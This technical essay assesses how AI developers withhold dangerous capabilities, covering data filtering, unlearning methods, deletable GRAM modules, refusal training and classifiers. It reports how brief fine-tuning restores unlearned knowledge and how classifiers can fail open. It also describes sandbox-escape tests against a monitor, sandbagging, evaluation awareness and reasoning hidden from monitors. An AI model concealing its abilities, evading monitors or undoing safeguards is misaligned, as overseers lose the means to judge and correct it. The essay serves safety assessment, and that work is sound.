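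A model with this failure improves on tests of the forbidden subject after training on permitted material, but such an improvement can be a false alarm. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models got better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

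A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, or a search tool can fetch it. Evaluators can test for this by asking the same questions with and without a source. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find the same abstract, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a fact stated in a single abstract, but less so for a task that requires combining many papers, where a capable model would help most. Rathi and Radford still see an advantage in filtering, because a model that has to work out the subject from a source will write down more of its reasoning, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

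The remaining way for a model to gain the capability is later training. Knowledge that is still in the weights comes back quickly, sometimes after fine-tuning on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models knew no more about biological threats than before, but a model that had learned the material and then had it suppressed quickly regained it. Rathi and Radford saw a similar contrast when they trained on medical text. An unlearned model improved steeply at first, while filtered models improved gradually. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is therefore an easy way to check a claim of absence, because a sudden recovery suggests that the developer only suppressed the capability.

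### What the two sets of questions give

If a developer releases the strongly filtered model as weights alone, its inability does not depend on a classifier, server or employee, and nothing in the model has to recognise a dangerous request. The data filter did have to recognise dangerous documents, but only once, before pretraining. It resembles the inspection of a weld in a reactor vessel, which has to be right when the vessel is made and cannot break down afterwards. The assessor therefore needs evidence about how the developer prepared the data, as well as tests of the finished model.

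How well filtering works also depends on the kind of capability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that it may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive language. Filtering is also difficult where harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Removing everything relevant to attacking computer systems would remove much of what defenders need.

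Models never trained on the material grade less well on how hard the capability is to restore. An attacker who can only write prompts has to supply the information each time, while one with the weights has to teach the model something new, which takes suitable data and computation. Viral sequences are largely public, so data is hardly an obstacle for protein models. For biological threats described in text, O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the attacker's main difficulty, but they did not test how hard it would be to assemble. Their result is also specific to the attacks they tried, since Rosati and colleagues later made a filtered model learn faster by first rescaling some of its weights.

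Evo 2's inability is about as self-contained as any in AI, but for some viruses, less than an hour of fine-tuning reverses part of it.

### Inherent safety characteristic or category A barrier?

An absent capability looks at first like an inherent safety characteristic, because no safeguard has to work to keep the model from using knowledge it lacks. Category A seems a poorer match because it covers barriers such as fuel cladding, which holds back fission products, and a well-filtered model has no virology knowledge to hold back.

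The IAEA's test is stricter than that, because no change of any kind may lead to an unsafe condition. A reactor delivered without fuel produces no decay heat and needs no cooling, but no engineer would call its design inherently safe, since the reactor exists to be fuelled. A general language model can likewise learn almost any subject from text, so leaving virology papers out of pretraining does not change what it is able to learn, and the papers are easy to obtain.

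The grade depends on which hazard the developer names. If the hazard is that the model gives users dangerous knowledge from its own training, a filter with very high recall can come close to eliminating it, provided that tests in which the model has no source to consult confirm the result. The assessor can then record an inherent characteristic "as released". If the hazard is that someone uses the published weights to get help with a virus, the papers, the attacker and the model's ability to learn are all still present. The missing training is then more like a category A barrier. It has no moving parts and needs no signal, but an attacker can get through it, and its strength needs separate proof. For an open-weight model, the second hazard is usually the one that matters.

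If tests show that the model still learned some of the material, the developer has reduced the hazard but cannot claim to have eliminated it, even in the model as released.

Narrow models come closest to meeting the strict test, provided the hazard is far enough from what they do. A protein model's inputs and outputs are amino acids, so it cannot explain a laboratory procedure to a novice in English. Giving it that ability would mean teaching it a language and a science from scratch, which is closer to building a different model than to restoring a missing capability. The claim that the same model cannot rank viral mutations is much weaker, because it already ranks mutations in every other kind of protein.

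## Grading removed capabilities: unlearning and deletable modules

A developer has to decide on data filtering before pretraining, so filtering can't help if a finished model turns out to know too much virology. The developer can then try to remove the knowledge by changing the weights. A developer who plans ahead can instead train the model so that virology knowledge collects in one part of the network, and delete that part later. Documentation may describe the knowledge as "removed" in both cases, but the evidence for removal is very different.

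### The strict standard and its missing reference model

The strict standard requires an unlearned model to be equivalent to one trained from scratch without the material. Such a model seldom exists for comparison, because training it would cost about as much as training the original, and a developer who could afford that could release the retrained model instead of unlearning.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows. As a substitute, they use questions about authors whom other researchers invented for a test set, and compare these with questions about Harry Potter, which most language models know well. No model can have learned about the invented authors, so the ignorance is genuine. But the test cannot show how a particular model would answer virology questions if its developer had left the virology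 papers out of its training data, because that model would still have picked up some virology from general biology.

The standard also doesn't define "the material". *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) adopts a distinction between untraining, which removes the influence of particular documents, and unlearning, which removes a broader concept or behaviour. A developer could untrain a model on 10,000 listed virology papers, meet the standard exactly for those papers, and still have a model with virology knowledge from other documents. For a dangerous capability, the right comparison is a model trained without any material on the subject, so the developer has to find all the relevant documents, as with a data filter.

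### Two unlearning methods, step by step

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. During ordinary training, the developer measures the model's error on a text with a loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.001 gives about 6.9. Gradient descent moves the weights, θ, a small distance η against the slope of this loss, or gradient, ∇L:

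θ ← θ − η∇L

To unlearn virology, the developer calculates the same gradient on virology text and reverses the sign:

θ ← θ + η∇L

After enough steps, the model gives the virology text a very low probability.

Gradient ascent does not reverse the small steps in which the model learned virology, which were mixed with steps on every other subject. According to Shankar and colleagues, it takes a new path from the finished weights and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. The loss also has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and can damage the rest of the model. Developers therefore often add a term that penalises changes on text they want to keep.

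Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead. The researchers who wrote the WMDP questions introduced it in 2024. The developer chooses a layer in the middle of the network and a random direction, u. The developer then trains the model on two kinds of text at once. On virology text, the training pushes the activations at that layer towards u. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to what they were in the original model. In simplified form, the loss is

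L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f is text to forget, x_r is text to retain, h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of an unchanged copy. The number c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the rest.

After this training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for any virology question, so the model answers badly. The loss rewards scrambling the signal to those layers but does not require changing the weights that hold the facts.

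### How much comes back after relearning

Shankar and colleagues reviewed three families of methods and found none that met the strict standard. The families were gradient ascent and its relatives; influence-based methods, which estimate how each training example shaped the weights; and methods that change only selected weights. Influence-based methods reach further into the model, but they rely on an approximation that does not strictly hold for deep networks. Changing only selected weights is more precise, but it assumes the developer can separate the target knowledge from everything else, which is only roughly true in large models.

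TRIAGE (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models, then gave the unlearned models a short, fixed amount of training on a small sample of the forgotten material. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on a test of general knowledge before unlearning. Guessing gives about 25% on either test.

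| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU, a later variant | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

RMU seemed to have removed most of the model's biology knowledge with little damage to the rest of the model, but brief training brought nearly all of it back. The training probably did not teach the model those answers, because the score rose by about 36 points, or some 460 questions, and a small sample of documents could hardly contain that many answers. Three other methods had left the model almost unchanged, and the same training raised its biology score by less than one point after each of them.

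Gradient ascent appears perfectly resistant to relearning in the table only because it severely damaged the whole model. The model was close to guessing on general knowledge too, even though Ataee and Triantafillou had included a term to protect other text. Such damage does not reliably prevent relearning. On another model, Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent also reduced scores to roughly chance, yet relearning restored about 17 points on average across biology and cybersecurity.

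The effect of an unlearning method can vary between models. RMU cut the WMDP-Bio score sharply on Llama and Zephyr, but on Qwen3-32B the score rose from 81.5% to 83.0%. A safety case that relies on RMU therefore needs results for the model it covers.

TRIAGE also measures where unlearning changes a model internally. It calculates how sensitive the loss on a given text is to each weight, and compares the pattern before and after unlearning. With RMU on Llama, the pattern changed by 7.1% for the target subjects, 6.0% for neighbouring subjects and 0.2% for general text. The change was fairly well confined to the broad field but hardly targeted the dangerous part of it. On small sets of neighbouring questions, accuracy fell from 78% to 60% in biology and from 75% to 50% in computer security.

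A large internal change does not show that the knowledge is gone. Among the 11 unlearned versions of Llama that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, those that changed more internally on the target subjects tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is partly expected, because a model that had lost no accuracy could not regain any.

### What a probe can still read

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (May 2026), Rupa and Andy tested whether a secret stays inside an edited model. They trained a tiny language model, with about 810,000 weights, until it always completed a secret sentence, then edited it until it almost never did. When they trained edited models on the secret again, it returned within one to three steps. After the edit, a probe fitted to the model's activations still distinguished the memorised text from similar text with perfect accuracy.

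The difference between one step and three means little, because the same test took two steps on the unedited model. Rupa and Andy also give no step count for a model that had never seen the secret, and such a model might learn one short sentence quickly too.

Rupa and Andy's second version of the experiment, with nine memorised passages, gives better evidence because it includes a clean model that had never memorised them. They trained the memorising model to imitate the clean one, without showing either model the passages. The chance of reciting a passage fell from about 98% to less than 1 in 30,000, and the two models became almost equally good at predicting other text. But the probe still recognised memorised passages 92% of the time in the imitating model, compared with at most 66% in the clean one. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ internally, so an assessor who compares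 only their answers has not fully checked the strict standard.

A successful probe does not prove that anyone could extract the passage, and Rupa and Andy suggest combining such audits with attempts to extract it. Their experiments cover memorised strings, and knowledge of a subject like virology may behave differently.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a convenient check for suppressed knowledge, but it can miss some. It exposed such knowledge in a suppressed model tested by O'Brien and colleagues. Rupa and Andy's edited model, however, did not output its secret after 50 steps of such training, although direct training brought it back almost at once. If knowledge returns during unrelated training, the developer probably only suppressed it, but if nothing returns, the assessor still has to try direct training.

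Probe scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. After Rupa and Andy applied their own suppression method to a small published model, one probe classified every held-out passage wrongly. Reversing the probe's answers would make all of them right, so an assessor who read 0% accuracy as complete erasure would be mistaken. Assessors should ask for the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy, whichever is larger.

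Measuring a model's internals cannot yet replace trying to restore the removed knowledge. Peleg and colleagues compared a model's activations on a question with and without the subject's name. Their measure cleanly separated known from unknown subjects in ten models. After unlearning, the measure correlated with how well attacks worked, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack.

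### Confining a subject to removable weights

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject through the whole network. Several groups have tried to prevent this spread from the start. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues built DEMix, a model with a separate block of weights for each subject area. It has no large shared block that is always active, so each block has to learn basic language for itself, and the model does badly on subjects with little text. Cloud and colleagues described a more general technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024), in which the developer chooses which parts of the network learn from which data. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues used this idea to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable portion of a language model's weights.

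Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) combine these ideas. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026). Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

Every layer of a language model of the usual kind contains a feed-forward block, a group of artificial neurons that processes each token separately. GRAM keeps a large core block in each layer and adds a small block for each chosen subject. A subject's small blocks across all the layers form its module. The main experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The output of the blocks in a layer is

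h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m₅E₅(h_in)

where E₁ is the core block, E₂ to E₅ are the blocks for the four subjects, and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1.

The developer labels the training text by subject, and the label determines which weights are active and which learn:

- On general text, the shared weights learn as usual. These include the core blocks and everything else outside the modules. In a fifth of the batches, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns, so that the core works with or without it.
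- On virology text, the core and the virology module process the text together. The virology module always learns from it, and the other three modules are off.
- The shared weights also learn from about half of the virology batches.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the shared weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In the realistic experiments they were frozen only about half the time. This matters for a grade because the shared weights did receive some training on virology.

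To remove the subject, the developer sets its switch to 0 or deletes the module's weights from the file. This removes one term from the sum, and the rest of the network runs as before. With four on/off switches, one training run gives 16 configurations. A developer who used filtering would have to train 16 models to match this. Roland and colleagues mainly report the five configurations with at most one module on. They also tested the model with all four on, and it still performed well on each subject, although they had never trained it that way.

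### How GRAM compares with filtering and unlearning

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. In their smallest experiment, they trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories and chose four topics to control, such as encounters with aliens. They then fine-tuned each model on a small sample from the removed topics. The methods they compared included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

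| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's ratio of 0.77 for a removed topic matches the 0.78 of the filtered model, which is the reference the strict standard requires. Even the filtered model's ratio is this high because a model can predict much of a story about aliens from its knowledge of other stories.

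The filtered model also serves as a control, which many relearning tests lack. Fine-tuning improved it from 0.78 to 0.87, so some of the improvement in such a test is new learning. After fine-tuning, the MaxEnt model nearly matched the ordinary model, while the filtered and GRAM models remained well short of it.

The results for realistic text were similar. With 800 million weights, GRAM performed about as well as filtering on general text and on both kept and removed subjects, and fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect. Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects as model size increased. This series did not include post-training unlearning, which they tested only at 26 million and 800 million weights. They trained each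 of the two largest models only once.

Anthropic writes that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew. The test exaggerates that trend because the attacker had 0.5 million tokens at every model size. That was about 1.3% of the virology text used to train the ordinary model with 800 million weights, but about 0.2% of the virology text used to train the one with 5 billion. Roland and colleagues say the attack represents a limited adversary.

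GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. In an experiment on models with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the text. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled documents as general text, and its average ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM switched on the core and all the modules for those documents, and its ratio was 0.60. They suspect that once a module specialises in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. If this holds for larger models, GRAM would reduce the harm from documents that a filter misses, although missing half of them is an extreme case.

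How well GRAM removes a subject depends on how often the shared weights are updated on that subject's text. In the stories experiment, the ratio for removed topics was 0.69 when the shared weights were never updated on those topics and 0.89 when they always were. After fine-tuning, these ratios rose to 0.78 and 0.97. More frequent updates also raised performance on kept topics, from 0.88 to 1.04. A developer who wants a better virology module therefore has a reason to choose a setting that removes less virology from the core, and an assessor needs to know which setting the developer chose.

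### What the experiments leave open

No production model uses GRAM. Anthropic says it has not applied the method to any of its own and is not sure it ever will. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take considerable work.

They also do not know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training might strengthen the separation or erode it. For example, if a developer fine-tunes the whole model on conversations that include virology, the shared weights could learn the subject. The assessor should therefore test the final model with the module deleted, and not rely on results from the end of pretraining.

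The evaluation measured how well the models predict text, which usually tracks practical ability but does not show whether a model could help with a laboratory procedure. GRAM also shares two problems with filtering. First, dangerous and useful knowledge may overlap too much for any method to separate them. Second, a reader of the work by Roland and colleagues asked whether deleting a module will still help once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves.

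### Why unlearning and deletion deserve different grades

On current evidence, a model whose developer has hidden a capability with RMU still has the knowledge, and its changed weights have to process virology text differently from other text. The inability needs nothing from outside the weights, but it is less self-contained than if the model had never had the capability. It is closer to refusal training than to ignorance, even though the model gives a bad answer instead of declining. It is also easy to undo. An assessor should grade the capability as suppressed, even if the documentation calls it something else.

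This grade should be the default for any method that changes a finished model, but a developer could earn a better one with evidence. The most useful evidence would come from running the same relearning test on the unlearned model and on a filtered model of the same size. If the unlearned model recovers the capability no faster, the developer can reasonably claim that it was removed. If a filtered model of that size is too expensive, the developer can compare smaller models, but then has to argue that the result also applies to the full-size model.

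Deleting a GRAM module removes the weights that hold most of what the model learned about the subject. The published model doesn't need to detect virology questions, and no setting can switch the module back on. The grade should therefore be close to that of an absent capability, with a note that the shared weights were trained on some virology text. How hard the capability is to restore needs separate evidence, because Rosati and colleagues showed that a model can lack information and still relearn it quickly.

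Another design that Roland and colleagues tested can justify an even better grade. They first trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on called an adapter for each subject. Deleting an adapter leaves the frozen model, which never trained on that subject, so the capability is absent in the strict sense, apart from anything the data filter missed. Adapters performed about as well as GRAM with one subject switched on, but generally worse with several on at once. They may also lack the capacity to learn a subject from a large amount of text.

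### If the developer keeps the module

GRAM's main purpose is to let a developer keep the module and offer it to trusted users, such as a vetted biosecurity laboratory. The grade then depends on which equipment the assessor examines.

If the developer publishes the weights without the virology module but keeps a private copy of the module, the published file depends no more on outside support than before. But restoring the capability may no longer require any training. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's contribution from zero to one restores performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model. In their largest model, each module had about 351 million weights, or roughly 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Anyone who stole the private copy could add it to the published model. To get the same result from a filtered model, an attacker would have to train it, or steal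 a complete unfiltered model if the developer had made one.

The assessor should therefore record who holds the module, how they protect it, and how much it would cost to steal, alongside the cost of retraining. A developer who destroys every copy avoids this weakness, but outsiders would find the destruction hard to verify.

A hosted service may keep the module on the same servers as the rest of the model, switched off for most users and on for a few. An ordinary user cannot reach the virology knowledge, even by rewording the question. But the service still has the capability, and withholding it depends on software that checks who the user is and sets the switch correctly. The assessor should grade the capability as suppressed at the level of the service, even if the same configuration would earn a much better grade as a published file.

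The assessor also needs to know whether the switch is fail-safe if the access system goes down. If the module stays on during an outage, every user gets the virology capability.

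## Grading suppressed capabilities: refusals, classifiers and concealed ability

A suppressed capability is still in the model, so its grade depends on what stops the model from using it. Developers may have trained the model to refuse or added a separate classifier, or the model may tend to underperform on tests without any developer having designed it to.

### What refusal training relies on

Refusal training is built into the weights and needs no outside service, but it works only if the model correctly classifies a request as dangerous. If the model misclassifies a dangerous request as harmless, it answers with its full ability, because the training did not remove any of it. The opposite error, such as refusing a nursing student's question about infection, is safe but unhelpful.

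Refusals can also hide ability from an assessor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, without alerting a monitor. The results appear in a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made in the least protected sandbox. But it refused to try in 64% of all its test runs, even though its external safeguards were off.

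If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, the model succeeded in about 16% of all runs there. Counting refusals as failures would then have made it look about a third as capable as it was. AISI excluded refusals, which is the right choice for measuring ability.

### What a classifier relies on

A classifier is a separate program, so it works only if it is running, receives the request and detects the danger. Anthropic relies on classifiers for its strongest models. In June 2026, it released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

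Fable's classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, but Anthropic found that it performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers handed the work to Opus 4.8. The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the new pair as the same underlying model and credited Fable's safeguards with making general release possible.

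The classifier hands high-risk requests to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safety then depends on the weaker model's limits and any safeguards it has, so an assessor needs evidence about that model too.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such methods completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

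Anthropic later suspended access to both models, and they returned around 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so the earlier test result could still be correct. But 1,000 hours without a success is only a lower bound on resistance, as are the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that filtered models withstood.

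### How they compare with category D

Refusal training needs no outside signal, so category D's extra conditions do not apply to it. A classifier sends a signal from outside the weights, so if the assessor is grading the whole service, category D is the closest match.

A classifier can easily meet some of category D's conditions. It is roughly like an instrument connected to a valve, both of which the category allows, and it can withhold an answer without waiting for an employee.

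The hardest condition for a classifier to meet is that the starting valve must perform a single action. A classifier has to judge new requests for as long as the service runs, so it is more like a pump. By that standard, an ordinary classifier is an active safeguard and falls outside the scale.

A service could come closer to a single action by closing an account as soon as the classifier flags a request. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of dangerous requests and its errors are independent. If the service only blocks the requests it flags, a user who sends 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past the classifier. If the service closes the account at the first flag, a user who needs three answers in a row gets them about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³).

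Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that misses one request will probably miss similar ones. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high, and the one-in-8,000 figure too optimistic. Closing accounts also shuts out legitimate users whom the classifier flags by mistake, so it is practical only if false alarms are rare.

### What should happen when a classifier stops

The IAEA calls a component fail-safe if its failure leads directly to a safe condition, without a redundant system having to take over. Several of its category D examples specify fail-safe logic for the signal that starts the system.

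A service is fail-safe against a classifier outage if it sends a reply only after the classifier has cleared it. An outage then holds back every reply, including those to legitimate users. If the service instead sends every reply unless the classifier flags it, the classifier stops blocking dangerous requests during an outage. A backup classifier may make the service more reliable but does not make it fail-safe, because the backup has to start and work.

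A service with a weaker model in reserve can also send requests to that model by default and pass them to the stronger one only when the classifier clears them. Requests then stay with the weaker model during a classifier outage. If another program has to detect the outage and redirect requests, safety again depends on a second system. Anthropic did not explain in its June announcement what happens to Fable when a classifier stops running, so an assessor would have to ask, and should preferably watch a test in which staff switch the classifier off.

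A classifier that is fail-safe against a crash can still miss a request while running, or approve everything after a faulty update. These failures are harder to notice than an outage. Refusal training cannot crash separately from the model, but it is not fail-safe against fine-tuning, because a model that loses its refusals starts answering the requests it used to refuse.

### The nuclear classifier and Khlaaf's objection

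Anthropic developed one of its classifiers with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025. The partners could not share information freely, because the NNSA had to protect classified material and Anthropic had to protect user data.

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran it on hundreds of synthetic prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected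 labels. The two repeated this process to improve the classifier's precision.

In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the test prompts must therefore have been harmful, because missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. In real traffic, by contrast, conversations about nuclear weapons are rare.

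The test also had too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare, though it produced none. If it had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms among 80 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.7%, or 37,000 in a million harmless conversations. Some false alarms did occur in use, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Software that reviews several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

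Anthropic announced the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". It cannot stop anything in conversations it does not monitor, so if it covered half the traffic, it would detect about 47% of harmful requests at best. Anthropic did not say whether a flag cut off the answer or what would happen in an outage. If a flag only leads to a later review, the classifier is like a gauge in a reactor's control room, which is useful to the staff but which an assessor should not count as a block.

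Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and called Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Gault (2025) covered her criticism in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

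Her conclusion follows if the dangerous capability is absent. The classifier would then not be the reason for its absence, and a detection rate of 94.8% would be no evidence of safety. But a model without classified information may still have the capability, because it might give useful help by combining unclassified physics and engineering.

Some evidence from biology suggests that models can do things their developers never specifically trained them to do. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated protein language models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's shell. The predictions concerned unpublished gene therapy candidates. This result counts against the general claim that a model is only as good as its data, though the trait was simple and the result does not show that Claude could help with a nuclear weapon.

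Anthropic's stated reason for the work also partly answers the objection. It wanted to monitor whether increasingly capable models could give users dangerous nuclear knowledge, which is a reason to have a classifier before anyone has shown that they can. Testing the model with the classifier off would show whether it can provide such knowledge. The NNSA's testing may have shown this, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement what its models had been able to do. Without such results, an outside assessor cannot tell whether the model has a dangerous capability for the classifier to suppress.

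### Ability that a model conceals

If a model hides an ability during a test (sandbagging), it may use that ability as soon as the test is over. This is worse for a safety case than a safeguard that sometimes fails, because the evidence of safety comes from the one setting in which the model behaves differently.

To hold back selectively, a model has to treat a situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that has this awareness and can deceive may try to look harmless during evaluation but behave differently in use. It adds that more capable models will probably be better at concealing their awareness.

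According to 凤凰网科技, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs of one test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, changed its behaviour or hid a dangerous ability. A careful model might often consider the possibility and still do its best.

The 96% figure makes the test results harder to interpret. An evaluator could try to measure the effect of this awareness by comparing runs in which the model raised the question with runs in which it did not. But a test with 500 runs would contain only 20 of the latter, and even in those the model might have considered the question without writing it down.

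Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). By these scores, awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The model could have chosen to behave better, to try less hard, or to do something unrelated to safety.

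Reading a model's written reasoning may not expose concealment either. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one of AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved would take the same student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

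None of this establishes that Mythos 5.2 deliberately underperforms. Evaluators could get more direct evidence by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, or by briefly fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the task. Until they have run such checks, an assessor should record a low score as "inability not established".

### How each mechanism grades

| Mechanism | What the inability depends on | What a fault does | What restoring the capability takes |
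|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model recognising each dangerous request | The model answers a request it misses | With the weights, often a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer |
| Classifier | A separate program that runs, sees the request and detects it | A missed request gets an answer, and the effect of an outage depends on the design | With the weights, nothing, if the model itself does not refuse; without them, a request the classifier misses |
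| Concealed ability | The model treating the situation as a test | The ability appears in use | Unknown, and possibly nothing |

Refusal training is more self-contained than a classifier, but that advantage matters little once the weights are public. If a hosted service uses both and refusals alone would not be enough, the service is only as self-contained as its classifier. Neither designed safeguard shows that the model is too weak to cause harm.

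### Why a developer may still prefer suppression

A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately made its safeguards too broad and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the biology safeguards later fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and that the new cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Anthropic also began to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits.

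The same model can also serve different users. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. Filtering would deny the capability to everyone, including people working on gene therapies, who benefit from being able to predict how a virus assembles. Operators can adjust active cooling systems during an accident, and a developer who discovers a gap in a classifier can similarly respond within weeks, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

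The safeguards still reduce performance for legitimate users. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The difference probably comes largely from tasks that the safeguards handed to a weaker model, so Fable's score measures the performance of the whole service and underestimates the model's own ability.

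If a developer can improve a safeguard in an afternoon, a faulty update or a decision to block less can weaken it just as quickly. The assessor should record the classifier's version and date, who is allowed to change it, and which users are exempt, and should repeat the tests after every significant change.

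## Measuring what it costs to restore a capability

One would expect absent capabilities to be the hardest to restore, removed ones easier, and suppressed ones the easiest. Measurements support that order only roughly, and in the most recent one, a treatment made a capability harder to restore than an absent one.

### How the measurement works

The tester needs two models of the same size, one treated and one untreated. The tester records the untreated model's score on the missing subject, then fine-tunes the treated model on that subject and scores it at intervals. The capability counts as restored at the first checkpoint where the treated model matches the untreated one. If the attack has used D tokens by then and the model has N weights, the computation is about

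C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor is 6 because training takes roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

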